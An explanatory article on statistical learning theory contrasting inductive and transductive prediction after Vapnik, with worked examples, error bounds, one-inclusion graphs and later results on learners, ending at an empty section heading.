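# Inductive and transductive prediction: Vapnik's distinction and what it changes

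## What is the difference between inductive and transductive prediction?

Inductive and transductive prediction are two ways of using past examples to predict new cases. Suppose a hospital's records show which past patients had appendicitis, and a doctor wants to know whether a new patient has it. An inductive method first uses the records to find a general rule that covers every possible patient, then applies it to this one. A transductive method predicts this patient's diagnosis directly from the records, without formulating a general rule. The distinction comes from the computer scientist Vladimir Vapnik, who with Alexey Chervonenkis founded statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of how well rules learned from a sample perform on new cases. Vapnik preferred transduction because a general rule covers far more cases than the ones we need to predict.

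An *object* is what one observes, such as a patient's symptoms or the pixels of a scanned digit. Its *label* is what one wants to predict, in these cases the diagnosis or the digit. An *example* is an object together with its label, and the *training set* is the collection of old examples, whose labels the predictor already knows. A *rule*, also called a model or classifier, is a function that assigns a label to every possible object, including objects that nobody will ever observe.

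Gammerman and Vovk (2008), in *Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning*, describe the difference roughly as follows. Inductive prediction first moves from the examples to a more or less general rule (the *inductive step*), then derives a prediction for the new object from that rule (the *deductive step*). Transductive prediction goes directly from the old examples to the prediction, which they call a shortcut. In symbols, an inductive method uses the training set (x₁, y₁), …, (xₗ, yₗ) to produce a function f, then computes f(x) for a new object x. A transductive method takes the training set and x together and returns a label for x.

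### Both routes on nine examples

In this example, the objects are numbers. Objects 1, 2, 3 and 4 have the label A, and objects 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 have the label B. The new object is 5.

An inductive predictor has to choose a rule before looking at 5. The obvious candidates are cut-off rules of the form "A below t, B from t upwards". Every cut-off above 4 and up to 8 fits all nine examples perfectly, so the predictor needs some further principle to choose between them. A common choice is the middle of the gap between the two labels. (The support vector machine, a classification method that Vapnik helped to invent, does the same thing in many dimensions.) The middle of the gap between 4 and 8 is 6, which gives the rule "A below 6, B from 6 upwards". Choosing this rule is the inductive step. The deductive step is to apply it to 5, which is below 6, so the prediction is A. The predictor no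 longer needs the nine examples, because it can label any other number, such as 7.3 or minus one million, by comparing it with 6. The prediction for 5 does depend on the choice of cut-off, since a cut-off at 4.5 fits the examples just as well but gives 5 the label B.

The simplest transductive method is nearest neighbours. As Vapnik (2006) describes it in *Noninductive Methods of Inference*, the method finds the k training objects closest to the new one, by some measure of distance, and gives the new object the most common label among them. With k = 1, the new object 5 is at distance 1 from 4 and distance 3 from 8, so its nearest neighbour is 4 and the prediction is A. The method does no work before 5 arrives, and it produces only a label for that object. It repeats the search for each new object, so the whole training set has to stay in storage.

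Even without a rule, someone still has to choose k. With k = 3, the prediction for 5 is still A, because its two nearest neighbours, 4 and 3, are both labelled A and form a majority whether the third is 2 or 8 (both are at distance 3). With k = 9, all the old examples vote, and B wins by five to four for 5 and for any other object.

Gammerman and Vovk's typical inductive steps are estimating a parameter in statistics and finding an approximating function in statistical learning theory. The cut-off at 6 is a very small example of the second. Their transductive examples are estimating a future observation and nearest neighbours. A hydrologist with fifty years of flood levels could work inductively by estimating the mean and spread of a probability distribution, then using that distribution to predict whatever she likes about any coming year. She could instead work transductively by using the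 fifty levels to give a range for next year's flood without estimating the distribution.

Gammerman (2025), in *Inaugural Lecture Machine learning*, first delivered in 1996, describes the same contrast in philosophical terms. The usual path goes from the particular to the general (induction) and then back to the particular (deduction), while transduction goes directly from particular to particular.

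### Two ideas under one word

"Transduction" covers two ideas that writers often treat as one. The first is that the predictor outputs labels for the new objects without producing a general rule. The second is that the predictor uses the new objects, still unlabelled, as data before it labels any of them.

Nearest neighbours resembles transduction in having no general rule, but in little else. The new object determines which old objects the method uses, but other new objects have no influence on the prediction. Suppose that 5 arrives together with 5.5, 6, 6.5, 7 and 7.5. With k = 1, nearest neighbours still compares 5 only with the nine old objects, finds that 4 is the closest, and predicts A.

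Another method puts the boundary in the widest gap between the last A and the first B, counting old and new objects alike. If 5 comes alone, the widest gap is from 5 to 8, so the boundary goes there and 5 gets the label A. If 5 comes with the five other new objects, the widest gap is from 4 to 5, so the boundary falls at 4.5 and all six new objects get the label B. The old labels are the same in both cases, and the prediction for 5 changes only because of the other new objects. Such methods assume that objects of one class tend to form clusters, so the boundary between classes should run through a region with few objects (Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien, 2006, *Semi-Supervised Learning*). Whether B is the better answer for 5 depends on whether that assumption holds, which cannot be determined from the nine labels.

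The widest-gap method uses the new objects as data, but it also produces a rule, a boundary at 4.5 that anyone could apply to objects arriving next week. Conversely, a method can make predictions without using the new objects as data and without producing a rule.

A method can make fuller use of a single new object than nearest neighbours does. *Learning by Transduction* (Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik, 1998) describes a method that adds the new object to the training set twice, once with each possible label, and compares the two "pictures". In the example, labelling 5 as A leaves a gap of 3 between the two groups (from 5 to 8), while labelling it B leaves a gap of only 1 (from 4 to 5). This method later developed into a way of attaching an error rate to a set of predicted labels.

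In Vapnik's formal setting, the predictor receives the training set and k new objects, and must choose, from a set of admissible strings of k labels, the one with the fewest errors on those objects. The output is this string instead of a function. With six new objects and two possible labels, there are at most 64 strings to choose from. In the version Vapnik worked out in his book, the admissible strings are those that some rule from a given set would produce, so rules still help define the problem even though the predictor doesn't output one.

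Other accounts emphasize one part of the distinction. *Transductive Inference for Estimating Values of Functions* (Chapelle, Vapnik and Weston, 2000) emphasizes estimating the values of a function at the points of interest without first estimating the function. Mohri's lecture slides, *Transduction*, emphasize the input, in which the learner receives the unlabelled test sample together with a labelled training sample. Mohri contrasts this with *semi-supervised learning*, in which the learner also receives unlabelled objects but must make predictions for all points, most of which it has never seen.

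The separation matters when someone reports that a transductive method has beaten an inductive one. Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien point out that the gain might come from solving a smaller problem, from the information in the unlabelled objects, or from both. Their book ends with an invented conversation between three researchers, based on real discussions with Vapnik, in which the three never agree on a definition. One says an algorithm is transductive if its solution depends on the test points it receives. Another objects that the point of transduction is that it makes no predictions for arbitrary test points. The same speaker classes local methods, which are close relatives of nearest neighbours, as inductive, although Gammerman and Vovk give nearest neighbours as a typical example of transduction.

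### Assumptions and guarantees

Both inductive and transductive prediction need an assumption that connects the old objects with the new. The standard one is that the examples are *independent and identically distributed*, meaning that each comes from the same probability distribution and no draw affects any other. *Exchangeability* is a weaker assumption, under which every ordering of the examples, old and new, is equally probable. For the ten numbers above, it means that 5 was as likely to come first or fourth as last. Independent and identically distributed examples are always exchangeable, but exchangeable examples need not be independent. If someone draws tickets from a hat without putting them back, the results are exchangeable even though each draw changes the odds for the next.

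A *hypothesis class* is the set of rules that a method considers or is judged against. In the worked example, it was the set of all cut-off rules, one for each value of t.

Learning theorists usually state what an inductive method achieves as an *(ε, δ) guarantee*: with probability at least 1 − δ over the training set, the method produces a rule whose probability of error is at most ε. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, at least 99 per cent of training sets lead to a rule that errs, on average, on no more than one new object in twenty. The remaining 1 per cent allows for unrepresentative training sets. Gammerman and Vovk use δ for the probability of reaching the accuracy ε, but it more commonly denotes the probability of missing it.

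### The idea and the name

The idea of transductive prediction is about twenty years older than its name. *Semi-Supervised Learning* traces it to Vapnik and Chervonenkis's *Theory of Pattern Recognition*, published in Russian in 1974, and to a 1977 article by Vapnik and Sterin. It also mentions a forerunner, Hartley and Rao's 1968 proposal to search the possible labels of the test objects for the combination that made their statistical model most likely, though they did not present this as a separate kind of inference. Philosophers had discussed inference from case to case well before that, under other names.

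Vapnik's 1979 book, published in English in 1982 as *Estimation of Dependences Based on Empirical Data*, distinguishes in its tenth chapter between estimating a function and estimating the function's values at given points of interest. Vapnik says he renamed these problems inductive and transductive inference only in the mid-1990s, after he understood how pattern recognition bears on the philosophy of inference. The other sources fit that date. Gammerman's 1996 lecture takes both the word and its diagram of the shortcut from Vapnik's *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory* (1995), and Mohri credits the transductive scenario to Vapnik's longer *Statistical Learning Theory* (1998). Vapnik's chapter in *Semi-Supervised Learning* dates the transductive mode of inference to the mid-1970s, but that date refers to the problem rather than its name.

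## Why did Vapnik regard the general rule as a detour?

Vapnik's preference for transduction follows from a maxim he applies to problems of every kind: "do not solve a more general problem as an intermediate step". Cherkassky (2007), in a conference tutorial, calls this the Keep-It-Direct Principle. Suppose a doctor wants a rule for recognising appendicitis. On Vapnik's advice, she should not start by estimating how probable every combination of symptoms and diagnosis is, because the rule requires much less than that. If she wants diagnoses only for the six patients in her waiting room, she should not start by looking for a rule. And if she only wants to fill two beds, she may not need all six diagnoses, since she can pick the two clearest cases and leave the doubtful ones undecided.

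Vapnik objects that the more general problem is usually *ill-posed*, meaning that the data do not determine a single answer, or that a slight change in the data can change the answer completely. The nine examples are a small case of this, since many different cut-offs fit them. *Problems of Empirical Inference Science* contrasts classical statistics, where the goal is to identify the unknown function behind the data, with Vapnik's own theory, where the goal is only to imitate that function, that is, to predict about as well as it would. Transduction requires this imitation only at the objects that someone has asked about.

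### Eleven labellings

The mathematical argument starts from the fact that infinitely many rules can produce only finitely many labellings of a finite set of objects. Vapnik calls the old and new objects together the *working set*. Two rules belong to the same *equivalence class* if they give the same label to every object in the working set. In the worked example, the working set is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12. Cut-offs at 5.5, 6 and 7.9 all label the first five A and the other five B, so they belong to one class, although they disagree about 7. If we slide the cut-off from left to right, the labelling changes only when the cut-off passes an object. The cut-off rules therefore produce only 11 of the 1,024 possible labellings of the ten objects, ranging from all B to all A.

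Two of the 11 labellings agree with the nine known labels. One changes from A to B between 4 and 5, which makes 5 a B, and the other changes between 5 and 8, which makes 5 an A. The predictor no longer has to choose between cut-offs at 6 and at 7, which made no difference to 5. But it still has to choose between these two labellings, which was the original question. Grouping the rules into classes therefore removes only the irrelevant part of the ill-posed problem.

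To choose between labellings, Vapnik ranks the classes by size and prefers large ones. One measure of size is the share of the rules that a class contains. If the cut-off may lie anywhere between 0 and 13, with every position counting equally, the class that changes from A to B between 5 and 8 takes up 3/13 of the range, and each of the other ten takes up 1/13. Another measure is the *margin*, the greatest possible distance between a boundary in the class and the object nearest to it. A cut-off at 6.5 is 1.5 away from both 5 and 8, while a cut-off between 4 and 5 can be at most 0.5 away from its nearest object. Both measures favour the label A for 5.

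In his chapter in *Semi-Supervised Learning*, Vapnik also proposes measuring the size of a class of rules with an extra set of objects, which he calls the *universum*. If the task is to tell handwritten 5s from 8s, the universum could be images that resemble digits but are neither 5s nor 8s. A class counts as large if its rules disagree about many of these images.

The ranking depends on where the objects lie, but not on their labels or on which objects are old and which are new. The error bound below relies on this condition, because a predictor who ranked the classes after seeing the labels could put whichever labelling happened to fit at the top. An inductive method has trouble meeting the condition because it has only the training objects from which to form classes, and so cannot rank them until the training set has arrived. Vapnik notes that the bounds for such after-the-fact rankings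 are worse.

### The bound from a random division

Suppose the working set has 1,000 objects, and someone picks 500 at random as the training half and reveals their labels. Take one labelling of all 1,000, written down beforehand, that is wrong about 100 of them. On average, 50 of these errors land in the training half, and only about one random division in a thousand puts 35 or fewer there. A labelling that does well on the training half will therefore very probably do nearly as well on the test half. The argument assumes nothing about where the objects came from, because only the division is random.

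In general, if each half has ℓ objects, the probability that a given labelling's error rate on the test half exceeds its error rate on the training half by more than ε is at most about e^(−ε²ℓ). The predictor, however, does not write down one labelling beforehand. It picks a labelling because it fits the training labels, and with many labellings to choose from, one may fit by luck. The bound allows for this by adding up the probabilities. With N labellings, the chance that any of them is off by more than ε is at most N·e^(−ε²ℓ). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives a bound that holds for all N labellings at once, with probability at least 1 − δ over the division:

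test error rate ≤ training error rate + √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ℓ)

For 1,000 different numbers, the cut-off rules produce 1,001 labellings. With δ = 0.05 the square root is 0.14, so in at least 95 per cent of divisions, a labelling that fits all 500 known labels gets at most 14 per cent of the other 500 wrong. If the 1,000 objects took only ten different values, there would be 11 labellings and the limit would fall to 10 per cent. With nine training objects and nine test objects, all different, the limit is nearly useless at 81 per cent.

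The ranking affects the formula through N. A predictor that commits to the top ten labellings can set N to 10 instead of 1,001, and one that commits to the top labelling alone brings the allowance below 8 per cent. This helps only if a highly ranked labelling also fits the training labels. The formula would also hold for a ranking that put the smallest classes first, so it gives no reason to think that large classes predict better. The idea that they do is an assumption about the data, much like the assumption that objects of one class form clusters.

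### The symmetrization lemma

An inductive guarantee has to cover every object that the predictor might ever meet, so there is no finite list of labellings to count. The standard proof gets round this with the *symmetrization lemma*. The proof imagines a second sample of ℓ examples, which learning theorists call a ghost sample because nobody ever collects it, and uses a rule's error rate on the ghost sample in place of its true error rate. The lemma is an inequality between two probabilities:

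P(some rule's true error rate exceeds its training error rate by at least ε) ≤ 2 × P(some rule's ghost error rate exceeds its training error rate by at least ε/2)

Suppose some rule's true error rate exceeds its training error rate by ε. Unless ℓ is very small, there is at least an even chance that the rule's error rate on a fresh sample (the ghost error rate) is no more than ε/2 below its true error rate. In that case, the ghost error rate is at least ε/2 above the training error rate. The event on the right is therefore at least half as likely as the event on the left, which explains the factor of 2.

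The right-hand side is a transductive problem, because drawing two samples of ℓ examples amounts to drawing 2ℓ examples and dividing them at random. The counting argument for a random division therefore applies. The remaining steps of the proof only loosen the result. The ghost objects are unknown, so the proof replaces the count N with an average over all the sets of 2ℓ objects that might turn up. The probability distribution is also unknown, so the proof replaces this average with the largest count that any 2ℓ objects could give. It then bounds the largest count with a formula in the *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of objects that the rules in a hypothesis class can label in every possible way. The VC dimension of the cut-off rules is 1, because a single number can get either label, but no cut-off makes the smaller of two numbers B and the larger one A.

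Vapnik concludes that the first and hardest step towards an inductive bound is to prove a transductive one, and that someone who needs labels only for the test objects can stop there. In the example with 500 training objects, using the lemma to get from the transductive bound to the inductive one raises the allowance from 14 per cent to about 29 per cent.

### Is the smaller problem easier?

The gap between 14 and 29 per cent comes from the proofs. The problems themselves may differ less in difficulty, or the one with the higher figure may even be the easier. Suppose someone fixes a single rule before seeing any data. With 500 independent training examples, Hoeffding's inequality puts the rule's true error rate at most 5.5 percentage points above its training error rate, with 95 per cent confidence. For its error rate on a batch of 500 test objects, the corresponding figure is 7.7 points.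 The true error rate is easier to bound, although it is the more general quantity, because the error rate on a batch also depends on which objects happen to be in it, and that chance variation averages out over the whole population.

For the cut-off rules as a class, Kolmogorov's inequality makes the ghost sample unnecessary. The inequality, which Vapnik quotes in his slides, limits how far the observed share of cases below any point can differ from the true share, at all points at once. Applying it once to the As that a rule labels B and once to the Bs that it labels A gives an allowance of about 13 per cent for all future objects. A similar refinement would presumably tighten the transductive figure too, but covering all future objects clearly does not require an allowance of 29 per cent.

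A smaller problem can also take more work to solve. Training an ordinary support vector machine means solving an optimization problem with a single best value that standard methods can find. Training the transductive version also requires searching through possible labels for the test objects, and Vapnik acknowledges that this makes the problem difficult.

Comparing the problems instead of the proofs requires asking what the best possible method could achieve. Tolstikhin and Lopez-Paz (2016) answered this for the worst case in *Minimax Lower Bounds for Realizable Transductive Classification*. They assumed that some rule in the hypothesis class labels every object correctly, that the class has a finite VC dimension d of at least 2, and that there are at least as many test objects as training examples. Let m be the number of training examples. When all the examples are drawn independently from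 one distribution, for every transductive method there is some distribution on which its average error rate on the test objects is at least about (d − 1)/(2em), where e is about 2.718. The best known lower bound for inductive learning is the same expression.

A simple case shows why knowing the test objects doesn't help here. Suppose there are 11 kinds of patient, one common and ten rare, with each rare kind making up 1 per cent of all patients. A coin toss decides each kind's diagnosis, and the hypothesis class allows every combination of results, so d = 11. Each rare kind has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from 100 training examples. The predictor may then see three patients of a missing kind in the waiting room, but it can't infer the result of the coin toss from their symptoms, so it has an even chance of misdiagnosing all three. Its average error rate is at least 10 × 0.01 × 0.37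 × 0.5, or about 1.8 per cent, which matches the formula.

Some methods that ignore the test objects come close to this limit. *Empirical risk minimization*, which picks a rule with the fewest training errors, gets within a factor that grows like the logarithm of m. A majority vote among such rules, which Hanneke proposed in 2015, gets within a constant factor. Tolstikhin and Lopez-Paz therefore conclude that transduction is in general as hard as induction. It cannot be harder in this sense, because a good rule can be applied to the test objects. Their comparison ignores constant factors, which can matter a good deal in practice, and leaves open what happens when no rule in the class is perfect. For a fixed working set divided at random, as in Vapnik's bound, their upper and lower limits still differ by a logarithmic factor.

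I think of the maxim as having two readings, and only one survives.

The results show that predicting the labels of particular test objects is not easier than finding a general rule simply because it is a smaller problem. But they concern the worst case, in which the test objects carry no information about the labels, so predictions may still improve when the test objects are informative.

The condition of finite VC dimension also matters. Suppose the objects lie on an unknown closed curve in the plane, with label A on one half and B on the other. A large batch of test objects traces out the curve, so the predictor only has to find the two points where the label changes. Without the batch, it has to allow for every possible curve. That hypothesis class has infinite VC dimension, so no fixed number of training examples is enough for all the curves.

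### The exchange of 2006

The invented conversation in *Semi-Supervised Learning* had covered much of this ten years earlier. Speaker B argues that transduction must be easier than induction, because a rule gives labels for the test objects but can't be recovered from those labels. Speaker C asks what happens when the number of test objects grows without limit. Speaker A answers that they eventually cover the whole space, so transduction turns into induction. If induction is harder, A continues, then adding test objects has made the problem harder, and it is absurd that extra information could do that. C suggests that the limit is induction plus complete knowledge of how the objects are distributed, which could be easier than ordinary induction if that knowledge bears on the labels. B replies that real sets of test objects are finite.

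A's puzzle appears in the bounds. For empirical risk minimization on a fixed working set, Tolstikhin and Lopez-Paz prove an upper bound that rises with the size of the working set. With d = 10, m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 13 per cent for 1,000 test objects and 41 per cent for two billion. Yet 1,000 objects picked from two billion are almost the same as 1,000 independent draws, and for independent draws another of their bounds gives about 21 per cent, whatever the size of the batch. A was right to be suspicious, because the rise comes from counting the labellings of a very large working set, not from any added difficulty.

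The speakers also disagree about ranking equivalence classes by size. C expects that one could construct cases where large classes predict worse than small ones, so that transduction would work only on benign data. A proposes that data are benign when nearby objects in a dense region tend to share a label. B answers, "Maybe yes, maybe no", and later accepts that transduction might do worse than induction on some distributions. When A objects that a better bound need not mean a better algorithm, B says that bounds still guide people in designing new algorithms. This is a weaker claim than saying that transduction is easier, and the later lower bounds do not contradict it.

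B's best example is a handwritten zip code. One person wrote all the digits, so a program can do better by reading them together than one at a time, because a clear 7 can help it identify a doubtful 1. C points out that the standard theory doesn't cover this example, because digits in the same hand are not independent draws. B agrees, and thinks transduction is probably most useful in cases like this, where the test objects have some special structure. The gain then comes from information about the writer in the other digits, and would remain even if someone also wanted a rule for that writer's future letters.

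### Later bounds

Vapnik's original bounds were explicit only for training and test sets of equal size. As Tolstikhin and Lopez-Paz recount, in 2003 Blum and Langford derived bounds that depend on how much weight the predictor gives each rule in advance, and in 2006 Cortes and Mohri extended Vapnik's bounds to sets of unequal size. In 2014 Tolstikhin, Blanchard and Kloft proved that error can shrink faster than 1/√m when the labels contain little noise. Tolstikhin and Lopez-Paz found a false inequality in Cortes and Mohri's proof. Their repair doubles the main term of the bound and covers only test sets at least as large as the training set.

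*Understanding Generalization in Node and Link Prediction* (Vasileiou, Stoll and Morris, 2025) applies the random division to graphs, such as a social network in which the predictor knows some members' labels and has to predict the rest. Linked members are often alike, so treating them as independent draws is unrealistic. Vapnik's setting does not require independence, because the network is fixed and only the choice of which members' labels the predictor sees is random. Vasileiou and colleagues study graph neural networks, which describe each member by combining information from its neighbours. They count the groups of similar cases needed to cover the data, whereas Vapnik counts labellings, and they judge similarity by comparing members' surroundings in the network.

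Such a bound applies only if the labelled members are chosen at random. If a company labels its most active users first, the bound no longer applies. The same problem affects one of the first applications of transduction, which Vapnik and Sterin published in 1977. They used data from one clinic to classify patients at another, and Vapnik recalls in *Semi-Supervised Learning* that transduction significantly improved the results. But dividing patients by clinic does not divide them at random, so his bound cannot explain the improvement.

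## Does every transductive method contain a hidden rule?

Vapnik's advice to skip the general rule assumes that a predictor can reach the labels without finding a rule. This is hard to do with a single new object, because a transductive method has to be ready for whatever object arrives. If we fix the training set and present every possible object to the method, one at a time and starting afresh each time, it returns one label for each object. That complete pairing of objects with labels is a rule. Gammerman and Vovk therefore call the distinction between induction and transduction "less than crisp" for plain predictions, which come without an error rate. The only real difference they see is the practical one of whether the predictor extracts the rule and stores it.

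Nearest neighbours, which was the standard example of a method with no rule, has a hidden rule in the nine-example problem when k = 1. Every number below 6 has an A as its nearest neighbour and every number above 6 has a B, so the rule is "A below 6, B above 6". The inductive predictor found the same rule by taking the middle of the gap.

Dughmi (2025), in *PAC Learning is just Bipartite Matching (Sort of)*, describes the step from method to rule as *currying*, a term from programming. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the usual name for learning with an (ε, δ) guarantee.) Currying turns a function of two inputs into a function of one input that returns another function. Multiplication takes 3 and 5 and returns 15. In curried form, it takes 3 and returns the function "triple", which then takes 5 and returns 15. In symbols, g: A × B → C becomes g′: A → (B → C).

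A transductive method for one new object takes a training set and an object and returns a label. We can convert it to an inductive method without changing its predictions, because fixing the training set leaves a function from objects to labels. We can also convert an inductive method to a transductive one, with the same predictions, by applying its rule to the new object and returning only the label.

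### Where the argument stops

The argument works only if the training set and the object together determine the label. In the widest-gap method they don't when several new objects arrive together, because the method counts old and new objects alike. Suppose there is an old object labelled A at 0 and another labelled B at 10. If 6 arrives alone, the widest gap runs from 0 to 6, so 6 gets the label B. If 6 arrives with 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the widest gap runs from 6 to 10 and all six objects get the label A, so no single function from objects to labels gives both answers for 6.

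When objects arrive one at a time, this method and nearest neighbours with k = 1 have the same hidden rule, "A below 5, B above 5". Their predictions differ only for batches, because nearest neighbours labels 6 as B whatever else is in the batch. So a method's hidden rule for single objects isn't enough to predict how it will label a batch.

One can recover a rule by treating the other new objects as part of the data. Suppose the batch contains 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and only the sixth object varies. The widest-gap method then labels the sixth object A below 7.5 and B above. But this rule holds only when the other five objects are 1 to 5, and a different batch would give a different cut-off. When the whole batch can vary, currying yields a function from batches to strings of labels, which is not a rule in the ordinary sense.

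The hidden rule also need not be of the kind we want. Learning theorists call a learner *proper* if it always outputs a rule from the given hypothesis class, and *improper* if it may output any function at all. Dughmi's equivalence holds only for improper learners. If we add a B at 2.5 to the original nine examples, the hidden rule of nearest neighbours predicts B between 2.25 and 2.75 and A just outside that interval on either side. This is a legitimate function but not a cut-off, so knowing that it exists doesn't help a hospital that wants a single cut-off to print on a chart.

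Limited computation can also make it very hard to extract a useful description of the hidden rule. Anyone can store the rule trivially, as a program that contains the training set, but that program is no shorter than the training set and no faster to use than the original method. With one measurement per object, the nearest-neighbour rule is a short list of boundaries, but with hundreds of measurements there can be far too many boundaries to write down. The hidden rule therefore exists, but possibly not in a form that anyone could read or check. Whether a person who uses the method thereby accepts the rule as a generalisation is a philosophical question.

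### The game with one hidden label

Learning theorists have studied the case of a single new object precisely, using a game between a learner and an imaginary adversary. The game goes back to *Predicting 0, 1-Functions on Randomly Drawn Points* (Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth, 1988). *Optimal Learners for Multiclass Problems* (Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz, 2014) states it in roughly the following form.

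The adversary chooses n objects and labels them all consistently with some rule in the hypothesis class. A random draw then hides one label, with each equally likely to be hidden. The learner sees all n objects and the other n − 1 labels, and predicts the missing one. Its error is the share of the n positions at which it would be wrong, on the worst data the adversary could choose. This is Vapnik's random division with a test set of one. Dughmi compares it to the puzzles in which each person in a group must guess the colour of their own hat from everybody else's, except that the adversary may hand out only the combinations of colours that the hypothesis class allows.

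Fitting the visible labels is not enough to do well in this game. Suppose two blood measurements give each patient a point in the plane, and a patient is normal if that point lies inside some rectangle with horizontal and vertical sides. The adversary picks 1,000 points. Four are normal, one each to the north, south, east and west of a centre. The other 996 are abnormal and lie to the north-east, on a straight line that falls from left to right.

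Suppose a learner picks any rectangle that fits the 999 visible labels. If the hidden label belongs to the eastern normal point, the rectangle may exclude that point. If it belongs to an abnormal point, the rectangle may extend to include that point and no other on the line, because every other point is either further right or higher up. The learner can therefore fit every visible label and still predict the hidden one wrongly in all 1,000 positions.

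A learner that always picks the *smallest* rectangle around the visible normal points does far better. This rectangle lies inside the true one, so the learner never labels an abnormal point normal. It mislabels a hidden normal point only if that point alone determines one side of the smallest rectangle around all the normal points. At most four points can do that, so the error is at most 4 in 1,000. In d dimensions a box has 2d sides, which gives Dughmi's figure of 2d/n.

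With independent examples and an (ε, δ) guarantee, by contrast, any rectangle that fits enough training examples is good enough, because a single rectangle that fits a large random sample is very unlikely to be wrong about much of the population. In the game there are 1,000 possible training sets, one for each label that might be missing, and each has its own hidden rule. If each rule is wrong about just the object whose label is missing, the learner fails every time.

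### The one-inclusion graph

Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth also found a way to work out the best play. Take three numbers in increasing order. The cut-off rules produce four labellings of them, which we can arrange in a path:

BBB — ABB — AAB — AAA

Each line, or *edge*, joins two labellings that differ at exactly one object, and the result is called the *one-inclusion graph*. An edge represents a case where the visible labels don't determine the hidden one. For example, if the learner sees A, a blank and B, the true labelling may be ABB or AAB, which the middle edge joins. If it sees a blank, A and B, the blank must be A, because no cut-off rule puts a B before an A.

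A deterministic learner resolves each doubt in a fixed way, and we can draw its choice as an arrow along the edge, pointing to the labelling it picks. If the labelling at the other end is the true one, the learner makes a mistake. The number of arrows leaving a labelling, its *out-degree*, is therefore the number of positions at which the learner would be wrong if that labelling were true. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz point out that every such learner corresponds to a way of drawing the arrows, and that its error is the largest out-degree divided by n.

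In the path, let every arrow point to the right, which means answering A whenever in doubt. One arrow leaves each of BBB, ABB and AAB, and none leaves AAA, so the largest out-degree is 1 and the error is 1/3. No other set of arrows does better, since every arrow has to leave some labelling. Randomizing the answers lowers the error to 1/4. Each of the three edges contributes one expected mistake, split between the two labellings it joins, so the average over the four labellings is 3/4 of a mistake. A learner achieves this average under every labelling by answering A with probability 3/4 when the first label is in doubt, 1/2 for the second and 1/4 for the third.

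With n numbers, the graph is a path of n + 1 labellings, and the error without coin tosses is 1/n. Haussler and his co-authors showed that for any class of two-label rules with VC dimension d, the learner can keep the error down to d/n. The graph, and every part of it, has at most d edges per labelling, so the arrows can always be spread evenly enough to meet this bound. Rectangles in the plane have VC dimension 4, which gives 4/n, the same as the smallest rectangle achieves. Li, Long and Srinivasan (2001) proved in *The one-inclusion graph algorithm is near-optimal for the prediction model of learning* that no algorithm can improve a bound of this kind by more than a factor close to 1.

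The method is impractical because the graph can have more than 10²³ labellings for 1,000 objects and a class of VC dimension 10, and the learner needs a new graph for each new object. Dughmi describes it as working out the learner's whole behaviour by brute force before looking at any training label. Currying still applies, so the method also contains a hidden rule, but nobody could extract it this way.

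### Many labels, and a rule outside the class

With two labels and independent examples, a proper learner such as empirical risk minimization loses little. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz showed that this is no longer true when there are many labels, and that some problems require an improper learner.

The construction is like a secret committee of 50 people chosen from 100. Each member carries a card that lists the whole committee, and everyone else carries a blank card. The people are the objects, the cards are the labels, and each possible committee corresponds to one rule, so a single member's card is enough to identify the rule.

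Suppose the learner only meets non-members, and its training set contains ten of them, all with blank cards. A proper learner has to name a committee of 50 from the 90 people it hasn't met, of whom 40 are non-members. If it picks at random, it puts about 22 non-members on the committee, so it misclassifies about 44 per cent of the 50 non-members it might meet. A learner that answers "blank" for everyone until it sees a list makes no mistakes.

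The second learner also does well when members appear. Either its examples include a member's card, which gives it all the information it needs, or members are probably so rare that it will seldom be wrong about one. The number of examples it needs doesn't depend on how many people there are, whereas the number a proper learner needs grows in proportion to the number of people. In an infinite version of the problem, no proper learner succeeds, however many examples it has.

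The rule "everyone's card is blank" lies outside the class, because every committee has 50 members. A transductive learner arrives at this rule without having to propose it. When asked about one person, it answers "blank", which is consistent with a committee of 50 that excludes that person and everyone in the training set. Each answer therefore agrees with some rule in the class, but no rule in the class agrees with all the answers. Dughmi describes this by calling transductive learners "improper by default".

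The same result holds in the game. If the adversary picks 40 of the 100 people, the learner that answers "blank" until it sees a list errs only when exactly one of the 40 is a member and the hidden card is that person's, which is at most one position in 40. In the one-inclusion graph for many labels, a single edge can join many labellings. Here, an edge joins the all-blank labelling and every labelling whose only list is on one particular person's card. The learner points all these edges at the all-blank labelling.

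The advantage in this example comes from being free to predict outside the hypothesis class. An inductive learner allowed to output "everyone's card is blank" does exactly as well. But a transductive learner has this freedom automatically, and Dughmi reports that every general-purpose method he knows of for learning with many labels uses the game and its graphs.

### Converting guarantees when some rule is perfect

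Currying converts a method from one setting to the other without changing its predictions, but it does not preserve guarantees. A low error in the game is an average over which label is missing, whereas an (ε, δ) guarantee has to hold for nearly every training set.

If a transductive method has error at most ε in the game with n objects, currying it with n − 1 independent training examples gives a hidden rule. The training examples and the next one are exchangeable, so the rule's error, averaged over training sets, is at most ε. The error could still be much higher for some training sets. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity exceeds twice its average at most half the time, so the rule's error is at most 2ε with probability at least one half.

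If we run the method on eight separate training sets, the probability that all eight rules have error above 2ε is at most 1 in 256. We can then use a further set of labelled examples to choose a good rule. This procedure increases the error by a constant factor and the number of examples by a factor of about log(1/δ).

Manfred Warmuth, one of the game's inventors, conjectured that the one-inclusion method needs no such repair because its hidden rule already has the best possible (ε, δ) guarantee. Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues refuted this in *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal* (2022), showing that the method, though optimal on average, can fail on too many training sets. Later work found a repair that needs fewer examples. It runs the method on the first n examples, then on the first n + 1, and so on, and combines the resulting rules. For most natural ways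 of measuring error, this adds on the order of (1/ε)·log(1/δ) examples, whereas using separate training sets would multiply the number needed.

The opposite conversion uses an inductive method with an (ε, δ) guarantee to play the game. The learner draws n times at random, with replacement, from the n − 1 visible examples, trains the method on the draws, and applies the resulting rule to the object with the missing label. If the draws had come from all n examples, including the hidden one, the guarantee would limit the average error to ε + δ. About 37 per cent of the time, n such draws would miss the hidden example, and only these cases correspond to the game. Even if every mistake fell into these cases, the error within them would be at most (ε + δ)/0.37, or about 2.7 times ε + δ. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 16 per cent. The conversion increases the error bound by a constant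 factor but needs no extra examples.

### When no rule is perfect

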